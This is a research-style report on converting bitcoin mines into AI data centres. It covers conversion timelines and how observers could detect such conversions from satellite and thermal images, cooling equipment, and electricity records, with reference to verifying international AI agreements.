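The delay changes which power supply looks cheapest. On electricity costs alone, solar panels and batteries rarely are. Once the cost of computing lost to the delay is included, a solar and battery system that uses direct current throughout is the cheapest option in 85% of the modelled locations in the continental United States. That share falls to about 55% if gas plants take three years instead of four. The grid is cheapest where its power is cheap and the wait is fairly short, as in East Texas and Georgia.

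The comparison doesn't include sites that already have a grid connection. Such a site would get the grid's lower prices without the wait to connect, so by the same method it should be the best choice almost anywhere, provided the halls are ready.

### Three timelines

The halls often aren't ready, so the time saved has to be worked out for the whole project. This example assumes a site with 200 MW of utility capacity, funding and a tenant in place from the start, and no delays. The project's length is the number of months from the decision to go ahead until all the chips are running.

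For the new site, we assume three months to secure the land and then 36 months for the grid connection. Design and permits take six months after the land purchase, and construction takes another 18. The developer orders transformers and switchgear at its own risk as soon as it has the land. The large transformers arrive 30 months later and the switchgear 18 months later. Installing and testing the chips takes three months once both the power and the halls are ready.

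The rebuild needs the same time for permits, switchgear, construction and chips. Its owner removes the miners and demolishes the old buildings during the six months of design and permits. We also assume that the power is firm, the utility requires no new study for AI use and the existing transformers are adequate.

The retrofit is for air-cooled chips in a sound building and reuses the main switchgear. Design, permits and removing the miners together take two months, and the refit takes four.

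| Step | New site | Rebuild on site | Retrofit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Land | Months 0–3 | In place | In place |
| Design and permits | 3–9 | 0–6 | 0–2 |
| Grid connection | 3–39 | In place | In place |
| Large transformers | 3–33 | In place | In place |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 3–21 | 0–18 | In place |
| Removing miners, and demolition if needed | None | 0–6 | 0–2 |
| Construction or refit | 9–27 | 6–24 | 2–6 |
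| Chip installation | 39–42 | 24–27 | 6–9 |
| All chips running | Month 42 | Month 27 | Month 9 |

On these assumptions, a simple retrofit saves 33 months and a rebuild saves 15. VanEck's claim of three years or more is therefore roughly right for the retrofit but too high for the rebuild.

The time saved depends heavily on the wait for a grid connection. If that wait is 2.5 to 5 years, the range Newkirk and colleagues use, the new site would open between month 36 and month 66, and the rebuild would save between 9 and 39 months. Even if the utility could connect the new site within two years, the site would not open until month 36, because the large transformers arrive only in month 33, and the rebuild would still save nine months. If the transformers also arrived within two years, the new site would open in month 30, and the rebuild would save only the three months spent on land.

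A new site with its own solar panels and batteries would also open in month 30 if the whole power system took 24 months from the purchase of the land. In that case, the rebuild's main advantage would be cheaper electricity. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that solar power with batteries costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour in West Texas, about five times their grid price for Houston, which they regard as a minimum.

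Delays also affect the projects differently. At the new site, the halls could be finished a year before the power arrives, so six months of bad weather and redesign would not change the opening date. The same delay would push the rebuild from month 27 to month 33 and cut its saving from 15 months to nine. The main risk to the retrofit is equipment. If it needed new switchgear that took 18 months to arrive and two to install, the chips would not be running until month 23.

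## Recognising a converted site in satellite and aerial images

In the example timelines above, the rebuild involves 18 months of construction and the retrofit only four months of refitting, most of it under an existing roof. An outside observer is therefore much more likely to notice the rebuild in images.

To recognise a converted site, an observer lists candidate sites, compares images of each one over time, identifies the equipment, estimates the site's capacity and then confirms the result from another source. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centres, describes the whole process in unusual detail in its *Methodology*. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres with satellite images, but it sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

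### Listing candidate sites

Observers usually find data centres by following leads rather than by scanning a whole country. Epoch AI starts with news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other people's databases. For example, it learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from a New York Times report. Its researchers knew the county but not the address, so they searched images of the area until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

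That method suits new sites better than conversions. A converted mine may have no freshly cleared land, and its buildings seldom match a cloud company's standard design. But large mines are easier to list in advance, at least in the United States, where publicly traded miners tell investors where their sites are and how much power each has. An observer can check each of those sites for changes. This works less well for privately owned mines and in countries where companies disclose little.

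Epoch AI's database lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

The AI computing missing from Epoch AI's database isn't necessarily secret, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and has added others as quickly as its staff could study them. At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The first 13 sites contributed an average of more than one percentage point each and the next 73 about 0.4 points each, although the world's total was also growing. Much of the rest is probably in smaller data centres, and Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW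 could add up to a significant amount. Many bitcoin mines are that size.

### Comparing images over time

Satellite images vary in sharpness and price. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images in which each pixel covers ten metres of ground, which is sharp enough to show when a developer clears land or finishes a roof. According to the Federation of American Scientists, identifying generators or a substation takes a resolution of about 50 centimetres, and the small fans on a chiller are usually visible only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres. A recent image that sharp can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

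Observers buy few sharp images, which leaves long gaps between them. At Dalton, Georgia, Core Scientific bought a vacant factory in 2018 and later rebuilt part of the site for CoreWeave. An image from August 2025 shows a mostly roofed building with no cooling units or backup generators, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2*. In the next sharp image, from February 2026, all the cooling equipment is in place. The two images can't show when in those six months the work finished, so Epoch AI relied on an announcement that put completion about four months before the second image.

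Images can also show that an announcement is wrong. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, the developer of the Ajman data centre, reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists checked an image taken on 3 April and found that the foundations were still unfinished. It judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures".

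The Federation concluded from Ajman and its other case, xAI's Colossus, that images are better for tracking construction than for discovering a data centre or following its operation. Construction changes large areas of ground, and older images of it are easy to obtain. A finished data centre changes little from month to month, apart from the cars outside, and its buildings may be too generic to recognise for an observer who doesn't know where to look. A retrofit is harder to track from the start, because it involves little outdoor construction.

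### Three signs, and which of them a mine already shows

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

1. **Cooling equipment outside the building.** This usually consists of rectangular units with fans on top, around the hall or on its roof. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones.
2. **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel generators in long boxes, set out in a row beside the hall. They have no fans on top, but sometimes have visible exhaust stacks.
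3. **A substation.** In the United States, this typically looks like a grey slab with transformers and cables on it. In China a building often covers it.

The cooling equipment stands outdoors because modern AI racks are too dense for wall fans to cool, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains.

A mine already has some of these features. The table compares a working mine with the two kinds of conversion, although individual sites vary.

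| Feature | Working mine | After an air-cooled retrofit | After a rebuild on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | Present | Little or no change | Often more transformers |
| Cooling | Fans in sheds or containers, sometimes outdoor coolers | May look much the same | New rows of chillers, coolers or towers |
| Backup generators | Usually absent | Added if the tenant wants them | New rows beside the halls |
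| Buildings | Sheds or containers | Unchanged | New halls, sometimes after demolition |

The substation doesn't show whether the owner has switched to AI, because the mine needed it too. Fans are also a weak clue, since most mines have thousands of them, and even a liquid-cooled mine needs outdoor equipment to remove heat. Hut 8's liquid-cooled mine, probably the one it is converting for its December tenant, may therefore have looked a little like an AI data centre before any AI chips arrived.

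Backup generators are a more informative sign, because most mines have none. When a row of them appears at a mine, the owner has probably found, or hopes to find, a tenant that cares about outages. That tenant could be an ordinary cloud company rather than an AI company, because data centres of every kind have backup generators.

Existing equipment at other industrial sites can be mistaken for evidence of a conversion. A smelter already has a substation big enough for an AI campus, and an old power plant may also have cooling towers and a switchyard. A factory usually has much less electrical equipment, so a large new substation there is a stronger sign of conversion than it would be at a cryptocurrency mine. At any of these sites, the observer needs an image from before the conversion to know which equipment is new. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that a substation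 next to a data hall may serve someone else.

### What a rebuild shows and a retrofit may not

A rebuild on site goes through most of the same visible stages as a new data centre. At Pecos, Texas, Core Scientific already had mining halls, a substation and a field of containers for mining machines. The precast concrete walls of its first AI hall arrived in April 2026, according to Baxtel's *Core Scientific*. Images from before and after would show a new building going up.

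At the end of September 2025, TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site had 245 MW of energised bitcoin mining and only 22.5 MW of AI and similar computing, according to Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner*. AI made up about 8% of the site's capacity, so an observer could have learned almost nothing about the conversion from the total power or the substation, but the new halls were much easier to see.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* follows three of them through two sets of images:

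| Building | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-3 | Shell and cooling equipment in place | Complete |
| CB-4 | Shell unfinished, with 17 cooling units already on the roof | Mostly complete, with generators still going in |
| CB-5 | Outline of the foundations | Shell complete and rooftop coolers about half installed |

The images also gave Epoch AI reason to doubt TeraWulf's schedule. The company had said it expected to energise CB-5 by the fourth quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thought this optimistic, given the pace of CB-4 and other projects, and allowed three more months for the building to reach full capacity.

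Retrofits leave much less visible evidence. In a retrofit like IREN's in British Columbia, the buildings stay the same, and there may be no new generators if the customer doesn't want backup power. Images might then show extra vehicles and packaging during the work, but afterwards the site might look the same as the old mine.

Before work began on a conversion at Core Scientific's Denton campus, a larger site, Epoch AI found a state building record for the project. The record describes a $110 million plan to turn an existing building of about 27,700 square feet into a data hall, starting in September 2026. Epoch AI expects the hall to add 20 MW of IT capacity by the end of May 2027. Cooling for 20 MW will probably be visible outside, but perhaps only late in the project.

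Even an image that clearly shows a conversion may not show how far along the work is. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* covers a former mine in North Carolina whose main hall and equipment yard looked substantially complete in April 2026. Epoch AI left its capacity estimate at 36 MW because the company had announced nothing newer. Three weeks later, Core Scientific said it had handed over all 65 MW.

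### Estimating capacity from the cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that his team focuses on cooling because it helps them estimate a site's power, and from that its computing capacity and cost.

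Epoch AI first estimates how much heat each unit can remove. It has a statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that uses the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it covers. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

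Cooling capacity has to exceed the IT power because the building's power supplies and lights also give off heat. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

The Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, allowed Epoch AI to check the first stage of this method. An image shows seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies:

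144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The estimate was within 1% of that figure. This is a strong result, but it covers only cooling capacity, for one type of equipment at one building. The observer still has to work out how much computing that cooling supports.

Epoch AI also knows the true cooling capacity of a second site, and it calls both estimates "near-perfect". Elsewhere, the model's predictions came to between 77% and 118% of other reference figures, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model had been adjusted to fit this reference data, so errors are likely to be larger at sites not in that data. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors are possible, because product specifications show that the same cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts,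 depending on how the owner runs it.

Misidentifying the equipment causes bigger mistakes. Epoch AI once got an estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method also fails when a building has no obvious fans outside to count. Amazon's standard data centre has this design and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks get denser, but a retrofit with air-cooled chips raises the same problem today.

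### A worked example

An observer might count 80 chillers at a converted mine and estimate that each can remove 1.8 MW of heat. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.2:

80 × 1.8 MW = 144 MW of cooling

144 MW ÷ 1.2 = 120 MW of IT capacity

120 MW × 1.4 = 168 MW of facility power

If the estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true IT capacity could be from 86 to 168 MW. Some of the chillers may also be spares. If ten were, the central estimate would fall from 120 MW to 105 MW.

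A site's history as a mine can help narrow the range. If the mine had a well-documented utility capacity of 200 MW, the site can support at most 143 MW of IT capacity at a peak PUE of 1.4. The observer can then rule out higher estimates unless the owner has enlarged the connection or added generation on site. The size of the connection may be much harder to find out at a new data centre.

To estimate computing capacity, the observer also has to guess which chips are inside. Epoch AI bases its guess on the owner's known purchases and the site's opening date, then converts the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. At its ratio for Nvidia B200s at a converted mine in Texas, 120 MW would support about 145,000 H100-equivalents. At its ratio for Google's TPU v7 chips at Lake Mariner, the same power would support about 169,000, though the chillers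 would look the same.

### Colossus from above

The Federation of American Scientists used xAI's Colossus, in its converted Memphis factory, to test how well an analyst can identify equipment at a working data centre. Three substations, gas turbines, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers around the main building provided the useful evidence. The building's large footprint and flat white roof would not have been enough to identify it.

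The city's utility had published the capacity of two of the three substations. The third looked about as big as the one listed at 150 MW, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This estimate agreed with the extra power the utility had announced.

Epoch AI's estimates from the site's cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 MW to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW. The Federation considers this a match, but a range that wide would have fitted almost any plausible figure. It shows that Colossus was a very large data centre, which was already public knowledge, but it is too wide to show whether xAI was using 50 MW more than it had declared.

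Counting turbines worked better, because they are large and stand in the open, so the observer did not have to model what was happening inside the building. In the spring of 2025, a flight commissioned for the purpose photographed 35 of them. The Federation thinks a satellite could have provided the same count. It counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 2025, within the limit of 15 that then applied.

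### Checking that the chips are running

A finished hall may stand idle for months while the tenant installs its chips, and it often looks the same in ordinary photographs before and after they start running. Thermal images can show whether the chips are running, as they did at Helios, a former mine in Afton, Texas, that Galaxy owns and is converting for CoreWeave.

Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* records the visible work on the first building. An image from August 2025 showed pads for backup generators and steel frames for chillers. By April 2026 the building looked substantially complete, and by 17 June all the cooling equipment and generators were in place. Neither later image proved that the data centre was operating. The first phase was due to be operational by the end of June. Epoch AI added two months for construction and chip installation, and assumed that the building would be running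 at full capacity by 30 August.

SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring, flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site on 31 July. SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (2026) reports that the heat exchangers were already giving off heat. Another industry database still listed the building's start date as 30 November, and SynMax itself had forecast early October from satellite data. Epoch AI's assumed date was much closer to the drone flight and may have been right, since the heat shows that some chips were running but not that all of them were.

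SynMax partly blames the site's history for the poor forecast. The old mine's structures and power connection were already there, so SynMax's automated image comparison had "less to flag". This is plausible but explains only part of the problem. SynMax also says that little changed in May and June because the hall already looked finished, but a new building would also look finished during its last months of indoor work. Epoch AI's analysts, who knew the site and looked at it closely, could see the conversion under way almost a year before SynMax's flight.

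Satellites can measure heat too, though at a lower resolution than drones. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a heat image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). According to SatVu, heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows clearly which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. SatVu sells such images, and its release includes no power readings that could confirm the claim.

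The release also describes the image as showing activity in near real time. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, concludes that the image was most likely taken in 2023, because SatVu's only heat-sensing satellite failed that December. The company launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects HotSat-2's images to show useful detail at data centres, but its own study used only ordinary photographs.

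According to the same article, the mine is probably Riot's and has a power demand of 700 MW. Riot has since refitted part of its Rockdale site for AMD's AI chips. Heat imaging might not reveal this change, because a mining machine and an AI chip that draw the same power give off the same amount of heat. A new image might show that the refitted building is warm, but the building could look much like its neighbours. The first 25 MW for AMD is also under 4% of the mine's demand.

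Researchers generally want a second kind of evidence because no single image can prove that a site has been converted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite, aerial and infrared images would be most useful alongside inspections of suspect sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes combining images with power data, since a site missed in one may show up in the other.

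### Are large data centres hard to hide?

Epoch AI argues in an explainer that the cooling systems of the biggest data centres are "large and hard to miss", and that a building with many giant chillers beside it is probably a data centre. It finds the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, somewhat misleading, because a project that needs gigawatts of power and thousands of construction workers would be much harder to keep secret today.

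Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less confident. They consider it very feasible to detect data centre construction by satellite, but think images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. They say it may even be hard to tell a data centre from another industrial building, though they accept that cooling may be the key difference. Infrared images could help show which sites are in use, because constant computing and cooling may keep a data centre within a narrow temperature range all day.

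These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different sites and owners. Epoch AI describes campuses of hundreds of megawatts, mostly built by companies that announce them. Scher and Thiergart are concerned with a government using state resources to break an agreement. They also expect that many smaller groups of chips in different places will be able to train a model together. One such group might have 5,000 H100s and draw about 6 MW. Four chillers of the size used in the worked example would be enough to cool it, and they would not stand out on an industrial estate.

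They therefore recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres, though they would still monitor data centre construction. Racks have become denser since their report was published in November 2024, which has probably made cooling a better clue. But Epoch AI's rule about giant chillers identifies a data centre without showing that it is used for AI. To decide that, its analysts depend heavily on announcements, permits and knowledge of who buys which chips, and an owner hiding a site to evade an international agreement would presumably not announce it.

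A converted mine of about 100 MW falls between the two cases. If the owner builds new halls with liquid cooling, Epoch AI's argument mostly holds, because rows of chillers and generators will appear where there were none. If the owner puts air-cooled chips into the old sheds, Scher and Thiergart's doubts apply even at that size, because the site already had a substation, fans and a lot of waste heat.

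Neither kind of image can identify the user. At Helios, company statements, satellite images and a thermal flight all indicate that an AI data centre is running. Epoch AI is confident that CoreWeave owns the chips. It lists OpenAI as the user but labels this "speculative".

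## What electricity data can show about a site

A utility will almost certainly notice a new 200 MW data centre, because its engineers have to study the connection and local demand jumps when the site opens. If a mine that already draws 200 MW converts to AI, demand may not rise. Electricity records are therefore less useful for detecting conversions than for detecting new sites, though they show more than just the size of the load.

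### The case that conversions blend in

According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU*, an analyst searching utility records for AI would look for a large load that runs continuously and hardly changes between day and night. Few commercial buildings use power like that, but bitcoin mines, ordinary data centres, aluminium smelters, chip plants, paper mills and chemical plants all do. The utility can see a steady 10 MW load, they write, but it "blends with this reference class", and its size doesn't show that the site is used for AI.

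The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). The 101 mines whose maximum demand EIA could establish have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 102 MW each. The other 36 would add an unknown amount. EIA found the mines through trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' replies to members of Congress, so it probably missed some that publish little. The list is also almost three years old, and some of the mines have since been converted into AI data centres.

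Koopmanschap and Barten make a stronger claim about much smaller sites. They find "no externally distinguishing power signature" at about 100 kW, which is enough to run roughly 100 Nvidia H100 chips. The United States has millions of commercial customers of that size, many with refrigeration or other equipment that runs all night. Even at 1 MW, the power use of a group of AI chips could be mistaken for that of a large hospital, a hotel or a cold store. A 200 MW mine is 2,000 times larger than the 100 kW sites in their claim.

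A large site also has far fewer loads of similar size to blend in with. The paper cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. It gives no count for 200 MW, but the number must be much lower. A government that suspected a 200 MW site would have fairly few mines, smelters and large factories to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about satellites, which they think can reliably detect data centres above 10 MW. This threshold is based on one open-source image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. A retrofit in old mining sheds may look very different from the data centres in that sample, so it could be hard to recognise in images even if its capacity is well over 10 MW. Electricity data would help most at such sites.

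### The months when the site draws little power

Consumption usually can't stay level throughout a conversion, which weakens the blending argument. The owner has to remove the mining machines before the tenant can install AI chips in their place. In the example timelines above, a retrofit draws little power for at least four months and a rebuild for at least 18. At Keel's Moses Lake site, the low-power period will last at least eight months.

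The load tends to come back in steps, as at Denton, where Core Scientific delivered the halls over more than a year.

Monthly bills are detailed enough to show both the gap and the steps. A site drawing 200 MW for 30 days uses 144,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), while a site under construction uses a tiny fraction of that. However, a gap shows only that mining stopped. The owner may have run out of money, replaced old machines or waited for a better bitcoin price, as many had reason to do in the second quarter of 2026.

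There may also be no gap in electricity consumption. TeraWulf kept mining at Lake Mariner while it opened new AI halls next door, so the site's total consumption did not have to fall.

Once the chips are running, a monthly bill is much less useful for telling an AI data centre from a mine. EIA assumed that mines run at about 80% of their maximum, so a 200 MW mine would draw 160 MW on average. The AI data centre in the earlier 200 MW example, with 143 MW of IT capacity in full use, would average about 171 MW. That is 7% more, and the difference would disappear if the tenant left some chips idle.

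Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating how much computing a data centre has done from the energy it received. They expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations. At a former mine, the method also works only if the analyst already knows that the machines are AI chips, because mining machines could use the same energy without doing any AI computing.

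### What an hourly meter adds

Many miners switch off when power is expensive, so an hourly record of a Texas mine's electricity use would often show deep, short drops, many of them on the hottest summer afternoons.

An AI data centre, by contrast, tends to draw more power in hot weather because it needs more cooling. In the 200 MW example, the site's power draw would rise from about 171 MW to 200 MW in a heatwave. A 200 MW mine might cut its draw almost to zero on the same afternoon. An analyst with hourly data could see that difference after a few hot days.

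Some AI data centres can also cut their load, as the Phoenix trial showed, but probably not by as much or for as long as a mine can.

The test would work badly at some sites. A miner who pays a fixed price for hydropower has little reason to switch off, so the site's power use may look flat all year. An AI host that mines bitcoin with its spare power would still show drops, though smaller ones.

Mining also responds to the price of bitcoin, over months rather than hours. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) cites a Department of Energy model in which American mining used 0.58 terawatt-hours (TWh) more electricity for every $1,000 rise in the monthly price. This relationship is national, and an individual mine with cheap power and new machines may keep running through a long slump. Still, a former mine that kept drawing full power while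 nearby mines shut down would merit further investigation.

A data centre that mainly serves one region should be busier during that region's day, so its electricity use can follow a daily pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten expect data centres to show little daily variation, which is still possible because use would be flatter at a site that serves several continents or trains models during quiet hours. A clear daily pattern is therefore evidence against mining, though it could come from an ordinary data centre. Flat use fits mining, training and some kinds of inference equally well.

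### Swings within a second

Training has a more distinctive pattern of power use, but it changes too quickly for an hourly meter to record. Thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange results or save their progress, and their power use drops and recovers each time. Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, put these swings at less than a second and describe inference as comparatively smooth.

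The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, regards the swings in demand as a serious risk. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports, citing a NERC white paper, that demand during training can change by hundreds of megawatts in an instant. That must refer to very large campuses, since demand at a 200 MW site can't change by more than 200 MW.

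Mining machines don't keep time with one another. One model that the Congressional Research Service lists draws 3,276 watts, so 200 MW would run about 61,000 of them, ignoring the fans. If the power use of each machine typically varied by 10%, independently of the rest, most of the variation would cancel out. The typical variation for the whole mine would be:

10% × 200 MW ÷ √61,000 ≈ 0.08 MW

If the power use of 143 MW of AI chips dipped by, for illustration, 10% at the same moment, the load would fall by 14 MW, about 175 times the fluctuation from mining. The ratio is large because the chips' power use changes together, so a meter that takes many readings a second should be able to tell unsmoothed training from mining quite easily. It would be much less useful for telling inference from mining.

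The analyst would have to look for a repeated pattern, because a single sudden change could come from either a data centre or a mine. The Energy Systems Integration Group, which studies power grids, reports that both can ramp up or down within seconds, and that many of them may drop off together after a fault. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a transmission fault in Virginia that led several data centres to switch to backup power at once, which removed 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. A group of mines might have caused a similar drop.

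### Batteries that protect the grid also smooth the signal

Fast swings can strain generators and disturb other customers, so developers are adding equipment to absorb them. Mohammadi and colleagues sort this equipment into four layers:

| Where the storage is | What it can smooth or cover |
|---|---|
| Next to the chips | Changes lasting up to a few milliseconds |
| In the racks | Milliseconds to seconds |
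| In the building's uninterruptible power supply | Seconds to minutes |
| In large batteries on the site or the grid | Minutes to hours |

Nvidia's GB300 systems already include storage to smooth the chips' power use. The meter at the grid connection records the site's power use after this and any other smoothing. If the smoothing works well, the power swings from training may be very faint at the meter. Large batteries, such as xAI's in Memphis, can also flatten an hourly record.

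Fast meters will therefore probably reveal less about new AI halls than about older ones, especially if regulators require smoother loads. A smooth load would no longer be good evidence of mining, though strong swings would still be good evidence of training.

### Who holds the records

| Record | Best sign of a conversion | Main weakness | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | Months of low use, then a rise in steps | Mines also stop for other reasons | The utility and its customer |
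| Hourly meter | Price-driven shutdowns end and use rises in hot weather | Some mines never shut down for price | The utility, its customer and sometimes the grid operator |
| Sub-second meter | A repeated rhythm during training | Storage smooths it, and inference may not have it | The utility or site owner, if either has installed one |

The public can rarely see any of this electricity data. For large mines, it is often in private contracts with local utilities, according to Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington*.

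Utilities have their own reasons to install faster meters. Large computing sites can distort the smooth wave of alternating current, an effect called harmonics. Staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission have raised this concern in a case about rates for large users. NERC's industry guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), covers power quality monitoring. These measurements would go to grid engineers, who collect them to protect equipment rather than to find out what the computers are doing.

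The utility or grid operator often knows what kind of site it is supplying. By December 2025 ERCOT was tracking about 226 GW of requests from large users, and the Congressional Research Service reports that 73% were for data centres and 9% for cryptocurrency mines. ERCOT could produce that breakdown only if applicants had said what they planned to build. A conversion is therefore more likely to go unnoticed by outsiders than by the utility, unless the owner needs no new study and tells nobody. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a foreign government checking an agreement would need the utility's cooperation to see the records. It would also have to ask separately about any power generated on the site.

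### Why EIA dropped its survey of miners

In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration could estimate only that cryptocurrency miners used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity.

EIA estimated the electricity used by cryptocurrency mining in the United States in two ways. The first took the University of Cambridge's range for bitcoin mining worldwide, 67 to 240 TWh in 2023, and assumed that the US share was still 38%, as it had been in January 2022. That gave 25 to 91 TWh. The second assumed that known mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, ran at 80% of that capacity, which gave about 70 TWh. The 80% was based on information from only a few mines, and the estimate excluded mines that EIA hadn't found or couldn't measure.

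EIA wanted to replace these estimates with miners' own figures. On 26 January 2024 it obtained emergency clearance for a mandatory survey that miners would answer monthly from February to July. Two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. EIA withdrew the survey on 1 March as part of its negotiations with the miners. As of April 2026 it had not tried to survey miners again, according to the Congressional Research Service.

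The companies' complaint about haste is understandable, because emergency clearance let EIA begin collecting data before the usual period of public comment. The withdrawal doesn't show that the agency lacks the power to collect such data. EIA has since returned to the slower procedure, this time for data centres.

### What federal data exist now

EIA's ten regular electricity surveys cover organisations that produce, transmit, deliver or sell power (EIA, 2025), so a mine would normally appear only as part of a utility's sales. Mines at power plants are an exception. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, EIA found that generation rose sharply from 2021, when miners arrived, and that the plants used a growing share of it themselves. If the miners had later replaced their machines with AI chips that drew the same power, the same data would have shown little or no change.

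In March 2026 EIA started three pilot studies of data centres, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one site, on topics including electricity consumption, servers and cooling. EIA's head told Reuters that early questions also cover backup power, which would help distinguish AI sites from mines. But companies can decline to answer, as EIA (2026) confirmed in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that April.

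A permanent survey may follow. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on 27 November EIA proposed an annual form for every data centre with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027, and would publish only aggregate figures. The notice does not include the questions or specify whether answering would be compulsory.

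That would give the government a better estimate of national demand, but outsiders still could not tell which mine had become an AI data centre. The law that protects the answers generally limits them to statistical use, so an agency enforcing an AI agreement probably couldn't obtain them. An annual total also reveals less than a monthly bill. An earlier letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office included a request for hourly and peak consumption as well. Those figures would show much more about each site.

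It is also unclear whether mines would have to answer the survey. The proposed definition covers buildings for servers, storage and networking equipment, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). If EIA does not count mining machines as servers, a mine would first appear in the survey after its conversion, so at least EIA could see the change.

商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring EIA to add computing sites to one of its existing forms, and that federal regulators have approved a plan for utilities to report users of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads.

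A register would help an observer list candidate sites, but it would show a conversion only if it recorded what each site was used for. NERC's proposed reliability standards would treat AI data centres and mines alike, as "computational loads" of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). This makes sense for protecting the grid, but if the register used the same category, a 200 MW mine could become an AI data centre without any change to its entry.

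### Mining in China after the 2021 ban

China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, and many miners left. But the country still had about 21% of the world's bitcoin mining that December, second only to the United States, according to Cambridge figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. The service also cites reports that some miners kept mining illegally.

Cambridge estimates that Bitcoin mining worldwide drew an average of about 12.3 GW in 2022. If China's share stayed at about 21%, its miners were using around 2.6 GW, as much as thirteen 200 MW mines. This is the best historical evidence that gigawatts of a kind of computing can keep running in a country whose government has banned it.

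The estimate's 21% figure describes where mining pools (groups of miners that share their rewards) were concentrated, but the machines may have been elsewhere. The estimate also assumes that Chinese machines were as efficient as the rest. Cambridge's published figures by country stop in January 2022, so they cannot show how long the mining lasted.

A later survey, from 2024, suggests otherwise. It covered miners with about 48% of the network's hashrate, and China was not among the top five countries by power use. This evidence is inconclusive because respondents had to volunteer their figures, which miners breaking Chinese law would be unlikely to do, and the survey did not cover the other half of the network.

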